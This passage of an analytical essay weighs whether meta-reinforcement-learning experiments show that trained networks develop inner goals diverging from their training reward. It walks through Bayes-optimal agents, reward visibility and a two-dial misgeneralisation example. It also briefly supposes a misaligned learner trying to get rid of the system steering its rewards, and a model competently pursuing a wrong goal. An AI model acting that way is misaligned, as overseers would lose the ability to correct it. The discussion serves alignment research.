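The third figure is $0.5 + 0.5\times\tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5\times\tfrac{1}{2}$. Anyone can find the best rule by comparing all four by hand, and gradient descent or natural selection would produce the same rule if it reached the optimum. A player following it earns 0.5 on the first pull and 0.583 on the second. The player's performance improves with experience although the rule never changes, which is what the frozen-weight experiments measured. But the rule is a table with two entries, and it would be odd to attribute goals to it.

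Larger tasks work the same way. Researchers call them partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A player in a POMDP can summarise everything it has seen in a belief state $b$, which gives a probability to each possible hidden state $s$ of the world. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s')=\eta\,O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$, $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an ordinary bandit the hidden state is the list of payout rates. These never change, so the player only has to shift its belief towards the rates that fit the latest result.

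Such a belief is always enough for choosing the best action in a partly observed task, but many tasks need less, according to *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019). The game with two pulls needs only a record of the first arm and whether it paid. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) therefore makes a slightly too strong claim when it says an agent must keep such a belief to act effectively. Under either claim, a player with no record of the past can't do as well as possible, which is step 2 of Shah's argument.

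### How far the result should move anyone

Suppose someone is weighing two hypotheses about systems trained this way. Under $D$ their inner objectives diverge from the outer reward, and under $A$ they stay aligned with it. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new result $E$ on the odds:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid A)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the result is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the result. The table starts from a 20% probability of divergence. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

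| Result | Chance if goals diverge | Chance if goals stay aligned | Likelihood ratio | Probability of divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network with frozen weights improves at new bandits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 20% |
| The same, with a slightly lower chance under alignment | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 20.3% |
| A network follows a suspected proxy where the proxy and the reward call for different actions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |

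The meta-RL experiments belong in the first row, or at most the second. A network has to learn which arm gives reward whether its goal is the outer reward or something else that went with the reward throughout training. For the same reason, the experiments don't support the view that inner goals will stay aligned.

The experiments could still have changed the estimate of a reader who doubted the weaker claim, that training on varied tasks produces inner learners at all. Suppose this reader thought that claim 60% likely, and gave a 20% chance that such learners, if they appear, have divergent goals. The reader's overall estimate for divergent learners is then 12%, and it rises to 20% if the experiments convince the reader that inner learners do appear. Some people on the forum probably changed their minds in roughly this way.

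Shah would answer that the 60% was too low from the start. He wrote that he couldn't imagine how an intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning could fail to learn in this sense, since an intelligent system presumably learns quickly while it runs. The 20% figure, which is for the stronger claim, stays the same.

Evan Hubinger had raised his objection about internal structure before Shah commented, in a conversation with another researcher, Adam Shimi. He also told Shimi that nothing in Scholl's post was new, though he voted for it anyway. The bandit with two pulls illustrates his objection about structure. A player could follow the best rule by looking it up in a table, by updating estimates of the two success rates, or by simulating both choices and comparing how they turn out. All three methods pull the same arms, but only the last searches through options.

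### How close the networks come to the best possible player

Step 3 of Shah's argument, that reinforcement learning finds near-optimal policies, is an empirical claim. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested it in 2020, the year of the debate. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, they compared trained recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents. A Bayes-optimal agent knows the distribution that tasks are drawn from but not which task it has been given, and it earns the highest average reward possible with that starting knowledge.

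They chose 14 tasks whose optimal behavior they could work out exactly. In ten of these, the network only had to predict. For example, it saw the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and gave the probability of heads before each one. The other four were two-armed bandits, which the networks learned by reinforcement learning. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks on each task.

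Mikulik and colleagues first compared the networks' behavior with that of the optimal agents. On the prediction tasks, they measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the optimal ones. On the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. After training, the networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents on both kinds of task. The ten networks differed somewhat early in training and then converged on much the same behavior. To check the role of memory, Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks with access to only a few recent steps, and these did far worse.

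The second comparison examined what happens inside the network, so it partly answers Hubinger's objection. It treats each agent as a machine that moves between internal states as inputs arrive and gives an output at each step. One machine *simulates* another if every state of the second can be matched to a state of the first so that, given the same inputs, both move between matched states and give the same outputs. If each simulates the other, they carry out the same computation.

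To test this, Mikulik and colleagues did the following:

1. They gave the network and the optimal agent exactly the same inputs and recorded the states of both.
2. They reduced the network's state to as few dimensions as the optimal agent needs, between two and four. This kept at least 88% of the variation in every task.
3. They trained a small separate network to translate the states of one agent into states of the other.
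4. On 500 new episodes they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when one agent carried on from a translated state.
5. They did the same in the opposite direction.

The optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well. Translating a network's state into the optimal agent's terms hardly changed the output. States translated in the opposite direction did not always produce the right output.

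Mikulik and colleagues think this happens because training doesn't penalise the network for storing the order of coin flips as well as the totals. An optimal predictor needs only the totals, so it is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the network may end up in two different states. One state of the optimal predictor would then correspond to two states of the network, and a single mapping can't produce both.

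Low error in translating the states is weak evidence by itself. On the bandits, the error was already low for untrained networks, probably because a large random network turns each history into a different pattern of activity, from which another network can recover the totals. The agreement in outputs is better evidence that the trained networks use the totals the way an optimal agent does.

Later results from the same test are more mixed. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues extended the test to bandits whose payouts change over time, a cart that has to find a hidden goal, and other tasks. In one of these, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the treasure's.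 It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger and get an unreliable answer.

One study compared ordinary meta-RL networks with networks in which a separate part learns to predict the next observation and reward. Even when both kinds played optimally, the ordinary networks' internal states were further from the optimal belief states. On hard tasks where the agent has to seek out information, only the networks with the predictive part learned the optimal policy.

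So step 3 holds for small bandits and is less reliable elsewhere. The results of Duan and colleagues on the largest bandit had already suggested this, as had the many failed training runs on the Harlow task. Mikulik and colleagues themselves state the condition that the network must be able to represent the optimal policy and training must reach it. When training falls short, the theory of optimal policies doesn't predict what the network will do. But this gap in Shah's argument doesn't help the other side much, because exploring too little makes a network's policy worse without suggesting that it has a different goal.

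The theory also explains the differences between inner and outer learning that had impressed Scholl. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) gave the same problems to ordinary networks, which learn by changing their weights, and to trained recurrent networks with fixed weights. One experiment had five possible actions and five situations, each with its own correct action. The trained recurrent network took 4.3 times as many steps to learn the last situation as the first. The ordinary network took about 400 times as many, because what it had learned in one situation kept affecting its actions in the others.

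That ordinary network was very simple, and Rabinowitz had set it up to show this kind of interference. But he found a similar contrast when the problem was to estimate a linear relationship. When one component was 50 times weaker, the ordinary network took nine times as long to learn it, while the trained learner took only 1.05 times as long. Bayes-optimal inference shows the same pattern as the trained learner. The inner learner differs from the outer algorithm because training has given it accurate expectations about the family of tasks, and it can have these expectations whatever its goal is.

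### What optimal play implies about goals

The findings of Mikulik and colleagues are mildly good news about objectives on the training tasks. A network that matches the Bayes-optimal agent earns as much outer reward as any policy could without knowing the task in advance. If the network has an objective of its own, it does not give up reward on these tasks to pursue it.

The results don't rule out a network with a different objective that calls for the same actions. Suppose that in training every payout comes with a click, and that one network works towards payouts and another towards clicks. Both have to count successes and failures on each arm, and both pull the same arms. They would get the same score in the behavioral comparison. They could also get the same score in the simulation test, which compares what an agent has recorded about the arms and what it does next, but not the value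 it places on a payout. If a new machine clicked without paying, the two networks could act differently, and no measurement on the old machines would have revealed which was which.

The theory of optimal policies can't be used to predict what happens on the new machine either. "Bayes-optimal" means optimal for a given distribution of tasks, and if clicks always accompany payouts in that distribution, both networks are optimal. Which network results from training depends on the inductive biases of the training process, which Shah's argument doesn't cover.

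Some evidence shows how these learners behave outside their training distribution, but it mostly concerns skill. Rabinowitz trained a network to learn wavy curves made up of three particular frequencies. When he gave it curves with other frequencies, it didn't fit those frequencies at all, as though they were noise. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a related weakness in Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". People tend to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, but a Bayes-optimal agent treats unknown odds like known odds. A trained network might therefore act confidently in situations its training never covered. That could make a divergent goal more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the network has one.

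### Is there more to it than a good policy?

Nevan Wichers, who had raised the point about search, thought the networks might be following a very simple policy, such as one that picks the image with the most reward over the last ten steps in 90% of cases and picks at random in the rest. He also argued that receiving the previous reward as an input doesn't make these networks special, because the reward is just another observation to the policy.

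The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that researchers usually claim more than this. A rule that sticks with the winner needs only one unit to track the winning arm, and it isn't optimal. In gwern's account, the networks perform approximate Bayesian inference, and their activity stores the totals an optimal player would need.

Whether Wichers or gwern is right depends on the task. In the Harlow task, one picture is always rewarded, so a player knows which one it is after the first round, and a one-line rule is perfect from then on. Simple rules first become worse than optimal play in longer bandits. Suppose a player has four pulls, and the first arm gives a reward twice and then fails. Its estimated success rate is now 3/5, against 1/2 for the untried arm. A player who always switches after a failure moves to the arm with the lower estimate, while an optimal player stays. Wichers's own rule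 would also keep picking at random until the very end, when new information is no longer useful. The bandit networks of Mikulik and colleagues earned practically as much reward as the optimal agent, so gwern's description fits them better.

But this gives little support to the stronger claim. The optimal bandit player that Mikulik and colleagues programmed for comparison computes a score in advance for every possible count of an arm's successes and failures. During play, it looks up the two arms' current scores and pulls the arm with the higher one. Perfect inference therefore doesn't require planning ahead during play, let alone a goal that could outlast the game.

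Scholl defended his reading partly by arguing that nearly all the DeepMind researchers had published on machine learning before, so it was hard to believe that ignorance of basic theory explained their surprise. He was probably right that they knew the theory, but people who know a theorem can still be surprised to see it at work in a network that nobody built with it in mind. Their surprise is evidence of what they had expected and has little bearing on the network's goals.

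His other argument, from the model-based behavior in the two-step task, is stronger, because a policy that only responds to observations seems unlikely to behave that way. But Shah's reasoning also applies here. A player who ignores the transitions in that task earns less, so an outer algorithm that selects for reward will favour a network that takes them into account, even if the algorithm itself has no model. The result is again about equally likely whether the network's goals are aligned or divergent.

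Shah also complained more generally that he didn't understand what people meant when they discussed how likely "mesa-optimisation" was. If they meant the chance that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, he thought the experiments provided almost no evidence for it. If they meant the chance that a trained policy learns without gradient descent, he thought this was practically certain for any capable system. Under the second meaning, the term would apply to practically every capable system, so it couldn't be used to predict which ones will be dangerous.

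One reply in the thread defined the term as involving search, as Hubinger and colleagues had. That definition is specific, but the meta-RL results are weaker evidence for search than for the term's other meanings. To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to look inside it, as some have done with networks that seem to plan.

Another way to make the term more precise is to ask what kind of learning is happening. The forum user Vaniver distinguished locating a known task from learning a new one. Demski's post discussed the same distinction, which he took from the blogger nostalgebraist, who had applied it to the language model GPT-3. If GPT-3 is given a few worked sums and gets the next one right, it probably learned arithmetic in training and used the examples only to identify the task. Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for systems that learn something new. He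 said he had no idea whether the meta-RL networks qualified.

He also admitted that the boundary is blurred. A model that writes a parody of Harry Potter after one short sample is doing something new, but it relies heavily on what it already knows, and it couldn't do the same in an alien language. One commenter compared the difference to that between warm and hot water. Another pointed out that reinforcement learning can train a network to adapt to many slightly different robot hands in very few attempts, much faster than the outer algorithm could. But the network would be useless at a video game, which the outer algorithm could still learn.

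The meta-RL networks look much more like locators than like general learners. Each task is new to a bandit network only in the narrow sense that its exact payout rates did not appear in training. The network locates the task within the range of tasks that training covered. When tasks fall outside that range, as with Rabinowitz's curves, the learning fails.

This matters for the stronger claim because a divergent objective is most worrying in a system that stays competent when its circumstances change. A locator needs no general standard of success, since training can give it a suitable response for each task it might recognise. A system that could learn an unfamiliar task would need some way to tell whether it was doing well, and we would expect that to involve something like an objective. The 2016 and 2018 experiments did not produce such a system.

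## Whether the learner is shown its reward

Nearly all the networks of 2016 and 2018 received their reward as an input, so they could easily tell whether they were doing well. Tasks that provide this input are reward-visible. In a reward-hidden task, the learner has to infer from its other observations what earns reward.

Animals cannot observe their own fitness. A fox can feel hunger, cold and pain, but it cannot sense how a choice will change the number of descendants it has. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, gwern points out that some events that affect fitness happen less than once in a lifetime and usually go unobserved. No animal can observe the fitness of its remote descendants.

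Human goals may have diverged from fitness because people couldn't observe their fitness. If so, the meta-RL experiments left out the condition that caused the divergence, since a network that receives its reward as an input doesn't need a substitute for it. Much of the disagreement about the stronger claim is about how much this difference matters.

### Fast and slow correction

Kaj Sotala raised an objection of this kind in 2020. He argued that the outer algorithm in Wang and colleagues' work had selected the inner algorithm for doing the same task better, and would soon have corrected the inner algorithm if it had drifted towards something else. Evolution, by contrast, takes many generations to make a correction.

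"Soon" is best measured by how much the inner learner can do before the next correction. In the 2016 bandit experiments of Wang and colleagues, the outer algorithm processed the network's choices one episode at a time, and an episode lasted 5 to 150 pulls. A person makes far more choices in a lifetime, and natural selection responds only to how many descendants result. gwern compares this kind of feedback to running a business and learning only whether it has gone bankrupt, which is one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. The company can use an internal measure, such as its number of daily users, to guide those decisions. If the measure is misleading, the company will eventually fail, but a large one like Sears may take decades.

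Sotala's argument gives good reason to think that the networks did not sacrifice reward on their training tasks for some other aim. But the outer algorithm does not correct a divergence that leaves training reward unchanged, as with the agent that seeks red things while every door is red. The argument also applies only while the outer algorithm is running. After the experimenters froze the weights, the algorithm could not have corrected a network that drifted.

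Brains resemble a frozen network, since evolution, as gwern puts it, "plays no role at 'runtime'". But the frozen network still received the outer reward as an input, and people have no such input for evolution's objective.

Scholl replied to Sotala that the inner learner might optimise an estimate of reward, which can differ from the reward itself. Demski added that people can arrange their lives so that no correcting reward arrives. Sotala conceded part of this.

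For example, a diner might expect a good meal 60% of the time at their usual restaurant and 40% of the time at the one across the road. The first estimate is correct, but the restaurant across the road actually serves a good meal 90% of the time. A diner who always goes where the estimate is higher will never find this out. They see the reward from every meal they eat, but they never eat the meals that would correct their mistake.

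A learner can keep doing worse than it could in this way, but the cause is a mistaken belief. The diner wants good meals throughout and would switch after a few visits across the road. Learning algorithms for bandits try out uncertain arms partly to avoid this problem, and the meta-RL networks learned to do so too. Demski's point would support the stronger claim only if the learner knew that a reward was available and avoided it for the sake of something else.

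### Two loops within one lifetime

People sometimes avoid rewards on purpose. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) gives the example of a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. Byrnes imagines that an alien designed our brains and wanted us to take the drug, so it gave us a mechanism that detects the drug and makes us want more of it. The mechanism often works, but a person who understands it can defeat it by never taking the first dose. Byrnes remarks that practically every productivity hack is a similar scheme for managing the rewards one's own brain will produce later.

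Byrnes's "steered optimiser" differs from the arrangement in Hubinger and colleagues' paper. In that paper, an outer optimiser searches through possible algorithms, over what Byrnes presumes would be millions of episodes, and may settle on one that pursues an objective. In a steered optimiser, programmers write the inner learner and never reset it, so its whole existence may be a single episode. A second system monitors the learner in real time and sends it rewards. The learner learns what predicts those rewards, adopts that as a goal and plans to achieve it.

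Programmers might steer a system in this way because they can't write the goal into it directly. A learner that builds its model of the world from scratch has no concept of a paperclip at the start, so programmers can't tell it to make paperclips. They have to wait until it has formed the concept and then reward it when paperclips appear.

Byrnes thinks the human brain fits both descriptions. Evolution searched over whole brains. Within each brain, the subcortex (the older parts beneath the surface) steers the neocortex, which does most of the learning and planning. When someone tries a new food and loves it, the subcortex in effect gives the neocortex a new goal, and the person may plan a trip to a different shop to get more. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a later account of Byrnes's view, describes the steering part as mostly hardwired.

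The 2018 theory of Wang and colleagues, in which dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, is also about two loops inside one brain, both of which run within the animal's life. Evolution is a third process that comes before both, and the simulations don't include it.

| Outer process | Inner learner | Does the learner receive the outer reward? | When can the outer process correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
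| Weight adjustment in meta-RL | The network's activity | Yes, in nearly all the experiments | During training, after each stretch of experience |
| Dopamine, in the 2018 theory | Activity in the prefrontal cortex | Yes | Throughout life |
| Natural selection | The whole brain | No | Over many generations |

The argument from contraception belongs in the bottom row, and the meta-RL experiments belong in the top row, which is much more like the middle row than the bottom one. Anyone who cites the experiments and the human case as examples of the same thing has to explain why a result should carry over from a learner that sees its reward to one that doesn't. The result might carry over, but the two cases are alike only in that a slow process shapes a fast one.

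Even the middle row is uncertain. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) reports that animals inferred a hidden state of the task from where they had found rewards. The experimenters manipulated the animals' dopamine cells with light and concluded that dopamine did not cause these changes in belief. They then modelled the cortex as a recurrent network that learns by predicting observations, while the basal ganglia learn from reward which actions to take. In this model, the cortex uses reward as an observation to predict and make inferences from. If the model is right, "dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex" poorly describes how the cortex learns, and the human evidence about that pair of learners would need rethinking too.

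The person who avoids the drug is still the best example in support of Demski's reply. Unlike the diner, this person predicts the reward correctly, and they avoid the drug because of how it would change what they want later. In a forum discussion, Byrnes gave another example, a hermit who may spend years trying to come up with clever turns of phrase for a book, with no outside reward to correct that goal.

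But the person who refuses the drug may not be acting against the steering system as a whole. They may be protecting their health or their marriage, and on Byrnes's account the same system taught them to value those things. In that case they are giving up one reward because they expect others, and acting against one reward signal is a weaker conflict than acting against everything their brain rewards.

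A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a misaligned learner of this kind would want to get rid of the steering as soon as possible, so it might make a clumsy attempt while still too weak to succeed. Byrnes was reluctant to count on this, because the learner might not understand the reward signals until it could already plan around them. All of this assumes that the learner can foresee how a reward would change it. Nothing in the bandit and maze experiments suggests that those networks could do this or needed to.

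### Reward as the network's own target

A learner that sees its reward might also take the reward itself as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that people assume this too quickly. He argued that reward strengthens whatever led to it, and that an agent shaped this way need not care about reward. By his test, a "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting the reward without eating pizza to eating pizza without getting the reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world. Wang and colleagues used an algorithm of this type in their experiments.

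gwern replied that meta-learning undermines the claim even within that limit. The example is a choice between two arms, only one of which pays. First, train a simple network that has no memory and receives no input. If the left arm pays in training, the network learns to pull left. If the experimenter then stops training and makes the right arm the one that pays, the network goes on pulling left indefinitely. It has learned an action, and Turner's description fits it well.

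We can also train a recurrent network with the same algorithm, giving it its past rewards as input and occasionally switching which arm is rewarded. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then changes to the right one with its weights frozen. The outer algorithm has no concept of an environment or of a reward to aim for. According to gwern, it has nevertheless produced a policy that models the environment and maximises reward. Similarly, evolution can't plan, but it produced people who want to win at Go.

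gwern is right that one can't infer what a trained network pursues from the fact that the algorithm behind it merely reinforces. The same reasoning works in the other direction, as gwern also says: an outer algorithm that does plan can produce a policy that doesn't aim at reward. The example is less convincing as evidence that the recurrent network has reward as its goal. In *Evolution as Backstop*, gwern describes how training may compress all the careful inference into a rule such as "count recent failures and switch after a certain number".

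A calculation shows how well such a rule can do. Suppose the better arm pays 75% of the time and the other pays 25%, and the two swap places with a 2% chance before each pull. A player who was sure of having the better arm starts to lose. Each failure is three times as likely if the arms have swapped, so the player's probability that they have swapped goes up as follows:

| Failures in a row | Probability that the other arm is now better |
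|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 70% |

These figures include the chance of a further swap before the next pull. The best policy here is to switch after the fourth failure. A network could implement that policy by applying Bayes' rule, or by counting failures and switching at four. The counter responds to reward and earns as much of it here as anything could, but it's strange to say that it *wants* reward.

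Turner's pizza test would help, but it can't be applied to a bandit task, where pulling the better arm and getting a high reward are the same event. The 2018 simulation with the falsified signal came closest to applying it, but a network that used the signal only as evidence would have made the same choices.

Another of gwern's remarks is more relevant to the stronger claim. If the network also had an input that identified the rewarded arm, it would learn to use that input and could switch arms without a single failure. This network would still be shown its reward at every step, but training would give it little reason to use it. If the label later became wrong, the network might go back to using the rewards or might keep following the label, and its training would not have determined which. A visible reward protects against drift only if the learner had to rely on it in training. The networks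 in the bandit and Harlow tasks had to rely on it because nothing else indicated which arm or picture was correct.

### Training with a reward that is later withheld

Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, turned the missing condition into a formal problem in *What is inner alignment?* He starts from the design of Duan and colleagues and takes away the reward input. He calls the result "rewardless meta-RL", and it works like this:

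1. The software draws a new task, and the policy interacts with it over several episodes, keeping its memory throughout.
2. The policy receives observations but no rewards.
3. When the whole series of episodes is over, a reward function computes the total reward, and the outer algorithm uses this total to adjust the weights.
4. At test time there is no reward function, and the policy must manage with its observations.

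In Leike's toy example the tasks are bandits. Pulling an arm returns a list of numbers $o$, and the hidden reward is

$$r=f(o)$$

for some function $f$ that stays the same in every bandit. To do well, the policy has to learn an approximation to $f$, which can be written $\hat f$. Leike defines inner misalignment as a mismatch, at test time, between the reward function that the policy implicitly represents and the one that its designers want.

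The bandit networks of Wang and colleagues fell to chance performance without the reward input, because they had no other evidence about the payouts. In Leike's bandits, the observations provide that evidence if the network can decode them. Since $f$ never changes, the outer algorithm can train the network to do so over thousands of bandits.

The network's activity then has to store which arm produces which observations, because that differs from task to task, and the network can revise it at any time. The weights can store how good each observation is, because that never changes. Freezing the weights therefore also freezes the standard by which the network evaluates the arms, while the network goes on learning what each arm produces. This is a much better model of an animal than standard meta-RL, because animals learn where sweet fruit grows, but natural selection largely settled in advance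 that sweetness is good.

Leike's claim that the policy will do well only if it learns a representation of the training reward is slightly too strong. A policy only needs to rank the arms correctly, and if each arm always returns the same observation, any $\hat f$ that orders observations the same way as $f$ will do that. Training therefore constrains $\hat f$ even less than the formula suggests.

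### An example with two dials

Suppose that each pull of an arm shows the readings of two dials, $a$ and $b$. The true reward is the reading on dial $a$, but the policy never sees a reward. Throughout training the dials agree, so $a=b$ on every pull. Consider the estimates

$$\hat f(a,b)=wa+(1-w)b$$

where $w$ is the share of the estimate that comes from dial $a$. As long as the dials agree, this equals $a$ for every value of $w$. The outer algorithm cannot prefer one value to another, because they all lead to the same pulls and the same reward.

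Say that training happens to end with $w=0.3$. At test time the dials come apart. The first arm always shows $(1,0)$ and the second always shows $(0,1)$:

$$\hat f(1,0)=0.3,\qquad \hat f(0,1)=0.7$$

The policy chooses the second arm, which is worth nothing. If it has ten pulls and tries each arm once before settling, it earns 1 in total. A player who picked at random would earn 5 on average.

A learner that sees its reward, and learned in training to depend on it, tries both arms, gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second, and stays with the first for the other eight pulls, earning 9 in total. It may have started with the same wrong idea about the dials, but the second arm's reward of 0 corrects that idea.

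The value 0.3 looks arbitrary, but it's easy to see how a training process could arrive at it. Take the simplest possible case, in which the policy learns its estimate by ordinary linear regression, gradient descent adjusts one weight for each dial, and both weights start at zero. If both readings arrive on the same scale, the two weights always receive identical adjustments and end up equal, which gives $w=0.5$. If dial $b$'s readings arrive $s$ times as large, its weight grows faster, and the result is

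$$w=\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

With $s$ at about 1.5, $w$ is 0.3. The formula illustrates what an inductive bias is, although a deep network trained by reinforcement learning won't follow it. Dial $b$ had more influence on the estimate because its signal was stronger, not because the reward favoured it.

The choice between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is also the worst case, since one dial is high exactly when the other is low. Milder changes do less damage. Suppose that the readings on both dials follow bell curves of equal width, and that the policy with $w=0.3$ has to choose between two arms drawn at random. How often it picks the worse arm depends on how closely the dials still agree:

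| Correlation between the dials at test time | Choices that go to the worse arm |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0 | 37% |
| −1 | 100% |

Even when the dials are unrelated, this policy does better than guessing, because its estimate still gives dial $a$ some weight. Someone who looked only at average reward might attribute the drop to harder tasks. The table also suggests how to prevent the problem. If the dials had agreed only 90% of the time in training, a policy with $w=0.3$ would have picked the worse arm one time in ten, and the lost reward would have pushed the outer algorithm to raise $w$.

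### More than a regression error?

A sceptic could say that this is just regression. Someone fitted a formula to data in which two quantities were always equal, and the formula failed when they differed. Statisticians have long known about this problem, and they don't say that the formula has goals. A spam filter trained on data with the same flaw would make the same kind of mistake without being an inner learner.

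Leike anticipates part of this, accepting that it's in a way unreasonable to expect a policy to know which way to generalise. His concern is that the policy may competently optimise for the wrong goal, however hard it is to generalise correctly. The best real example he had seen was a maze experiment in which a policy trained to reach a yellow gem went to a yellow star rather than a red gem.

The two-dial policy is competent in a limited way. Unlike the spam filter, which doesn't search for anything, it still explores, remembers what each arm showed and settles on one of them. It earns less than a random player because it keeps these skills. If it had simply become confused, it would have earned about 5. A better explorer would earn even less, since it would find the arm with the highest reading on dial $b$ sooner.

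Still, in a bandit the word "goal" adds almost nothing to the number $w$, because the policy can only pull arms and $w$ is enough to predict every choice it will make between known ones. The word is more useful in Leike's example of board games. He imagines training a language model to play new games from their written rules, with a different game in each task. The model has to work out from the rules what counts as winning and then plan its moves. If players later describe a game in an unfamiliar way, for instance in another language, the model may misunderstand how to win. It could then play very well towards the wrong end and lose. The same mistake would govern every move, including moves in positions that nobody had foreseen, so it's natural to say that the model has the wrong goal. The difference from the bandit is one of degree and depends on how much skill the mistaken estimate controls.

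Leike's few-shot example is closer to how people use language models. In few-shot prompting, a user gives a model some worked examples of a task and then asks it to continue. If developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at this, a reward function scores its answers during training, but the model receives no reward while answering a user's prompt. It has to infer from the examples what the user wants, and it might infer the wrong goal and plan to achieve it.

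Leike writes that the most important next step would be to produce failures that surprise people who work in machine learning, and he doubts that the ones in his post would surprise anyone who had worked on meta-RL. Shah had said roughly the same about inner learners in 2020. A demonstration tells practitioners little if they would already expect a policy to follow some wrong cue when training never separated two cues. But it is harder to predict which wrong cue the policy will follow, or how often this will happen when training is reasonably varied. Leike's formal setup leaves both questions to experiment.

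His remedy is to retrain the policy. If the designers have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can correct the policy by running the outer algorithm on those tasks. In the two-dial example, a single observation of $(1,0)$ with its reward of 1 rules out every estimate in the family except $w=1$. Retraining in effect restores the fast correction Sotala relied on. Leike concludes that inner alignment problems reduce to problems designers already have to solve: judging reliably what the policy is doing, noticing when the tasks have changed, and, where mistakes are dangerous, having the policy explore safely until they have updated it.

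The designers also have to update the reward function quickly, because a policy can change its own circumstances. Leike imagines that the game-playing model is rude to its users. Many of them leave, and those who stay prefer different games, whose winning conditions the model misunderstands. The model's rudeness has led to the games that expose its error, and this may happen before anyone updates the reward function.

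The main difficulty is finding a reward function that designers can trust on the new tasks. Retraining works in the example because somebody knows that the reward is dial $a$. But the people who supply the new rewards have usually seen the same agreement between the dials as the policy has. If they judge the new arms by dial $b$, retraining will reinforce the policy's mistake.

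## Evolved and learned reward functions that differ from the outer objective

Animals learn from hunger, pain and pleasure rather than from their fitness, which they can't observe. Researchers have run small simulations of this kind of learning since the early 1990s. An outer process gives a learner a reward function, which the learner tries to maximise over its lifetime. The outer process then scores that lifetime by a separate measure, usually called fitness. These simulations resemble the human case more closely than the bandit and maze experiments do. The reward function that leads to the highest fitness is often quite different from fitness itself.

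### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem. In symbols, the best reward function is

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a candidate reward function, $E$ is an environment drawn from the distribution $P$, and $h$ is the history of one lifetime in which the learner pursues $r$ in $E$. $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime. The learner pursues only $r$, and the outer process uses $F$ only to compare reward functions.

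In their first simulation, an animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The locations of food and water change from one life to the next. Eating ends the animal's hunger for one step, and its fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty, and after it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Each life lasts 75,000 steps, during which the animal learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation.

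Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry nearly all the time, so the first row matters most, and it includes a 0.04 penalty for thirst. The baseline was the best "fitness-based" reward, which can assign different values to hunger and its absence but has to ignore thirst. All the reward functions that beat it penalised thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the animals didn't eat often enough.

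The second row looks odd because it makes a meal worth twice as much if the animal is thirsty afterwards. That case arises only when thirst returns just as the animal eats, so the number probably had little effect on fitness and the search selected only weakly for it over other values. An outer process determines the inner reward well only for common situations.

In a second simulation, the food is inside two boxes. The animal has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports a search over 54,000 reward functions for this task. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of a life of 20,000 steps. The best reward function for that version gives 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for a hungry step with a half-open box and −0.05 for any other hungry step. A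 hungry animal therefore gets the smallest penalty by opening an empty box. It spends half its life running between empty boxes, so it already knows the route when the food arrives. An animal with a fitness-based reward starts learning that opening boxes leads to food only after the food arrives.

The third simulation has the largest differences. An animal searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can see only when it is on the same square. After each meal a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The animal builds a model of its world and plans with it at every step, but the model wrongly assumes that the present observation contains everything relevant, so the animal keeps expecting food where it has eaten before. The best reward function that the search found was

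$$r=0.147\,e+0.989\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $e$ is 1 if the animal has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took ten steps ago earns about 0.89, while eating adds 0.147. These are the average numbers of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps:

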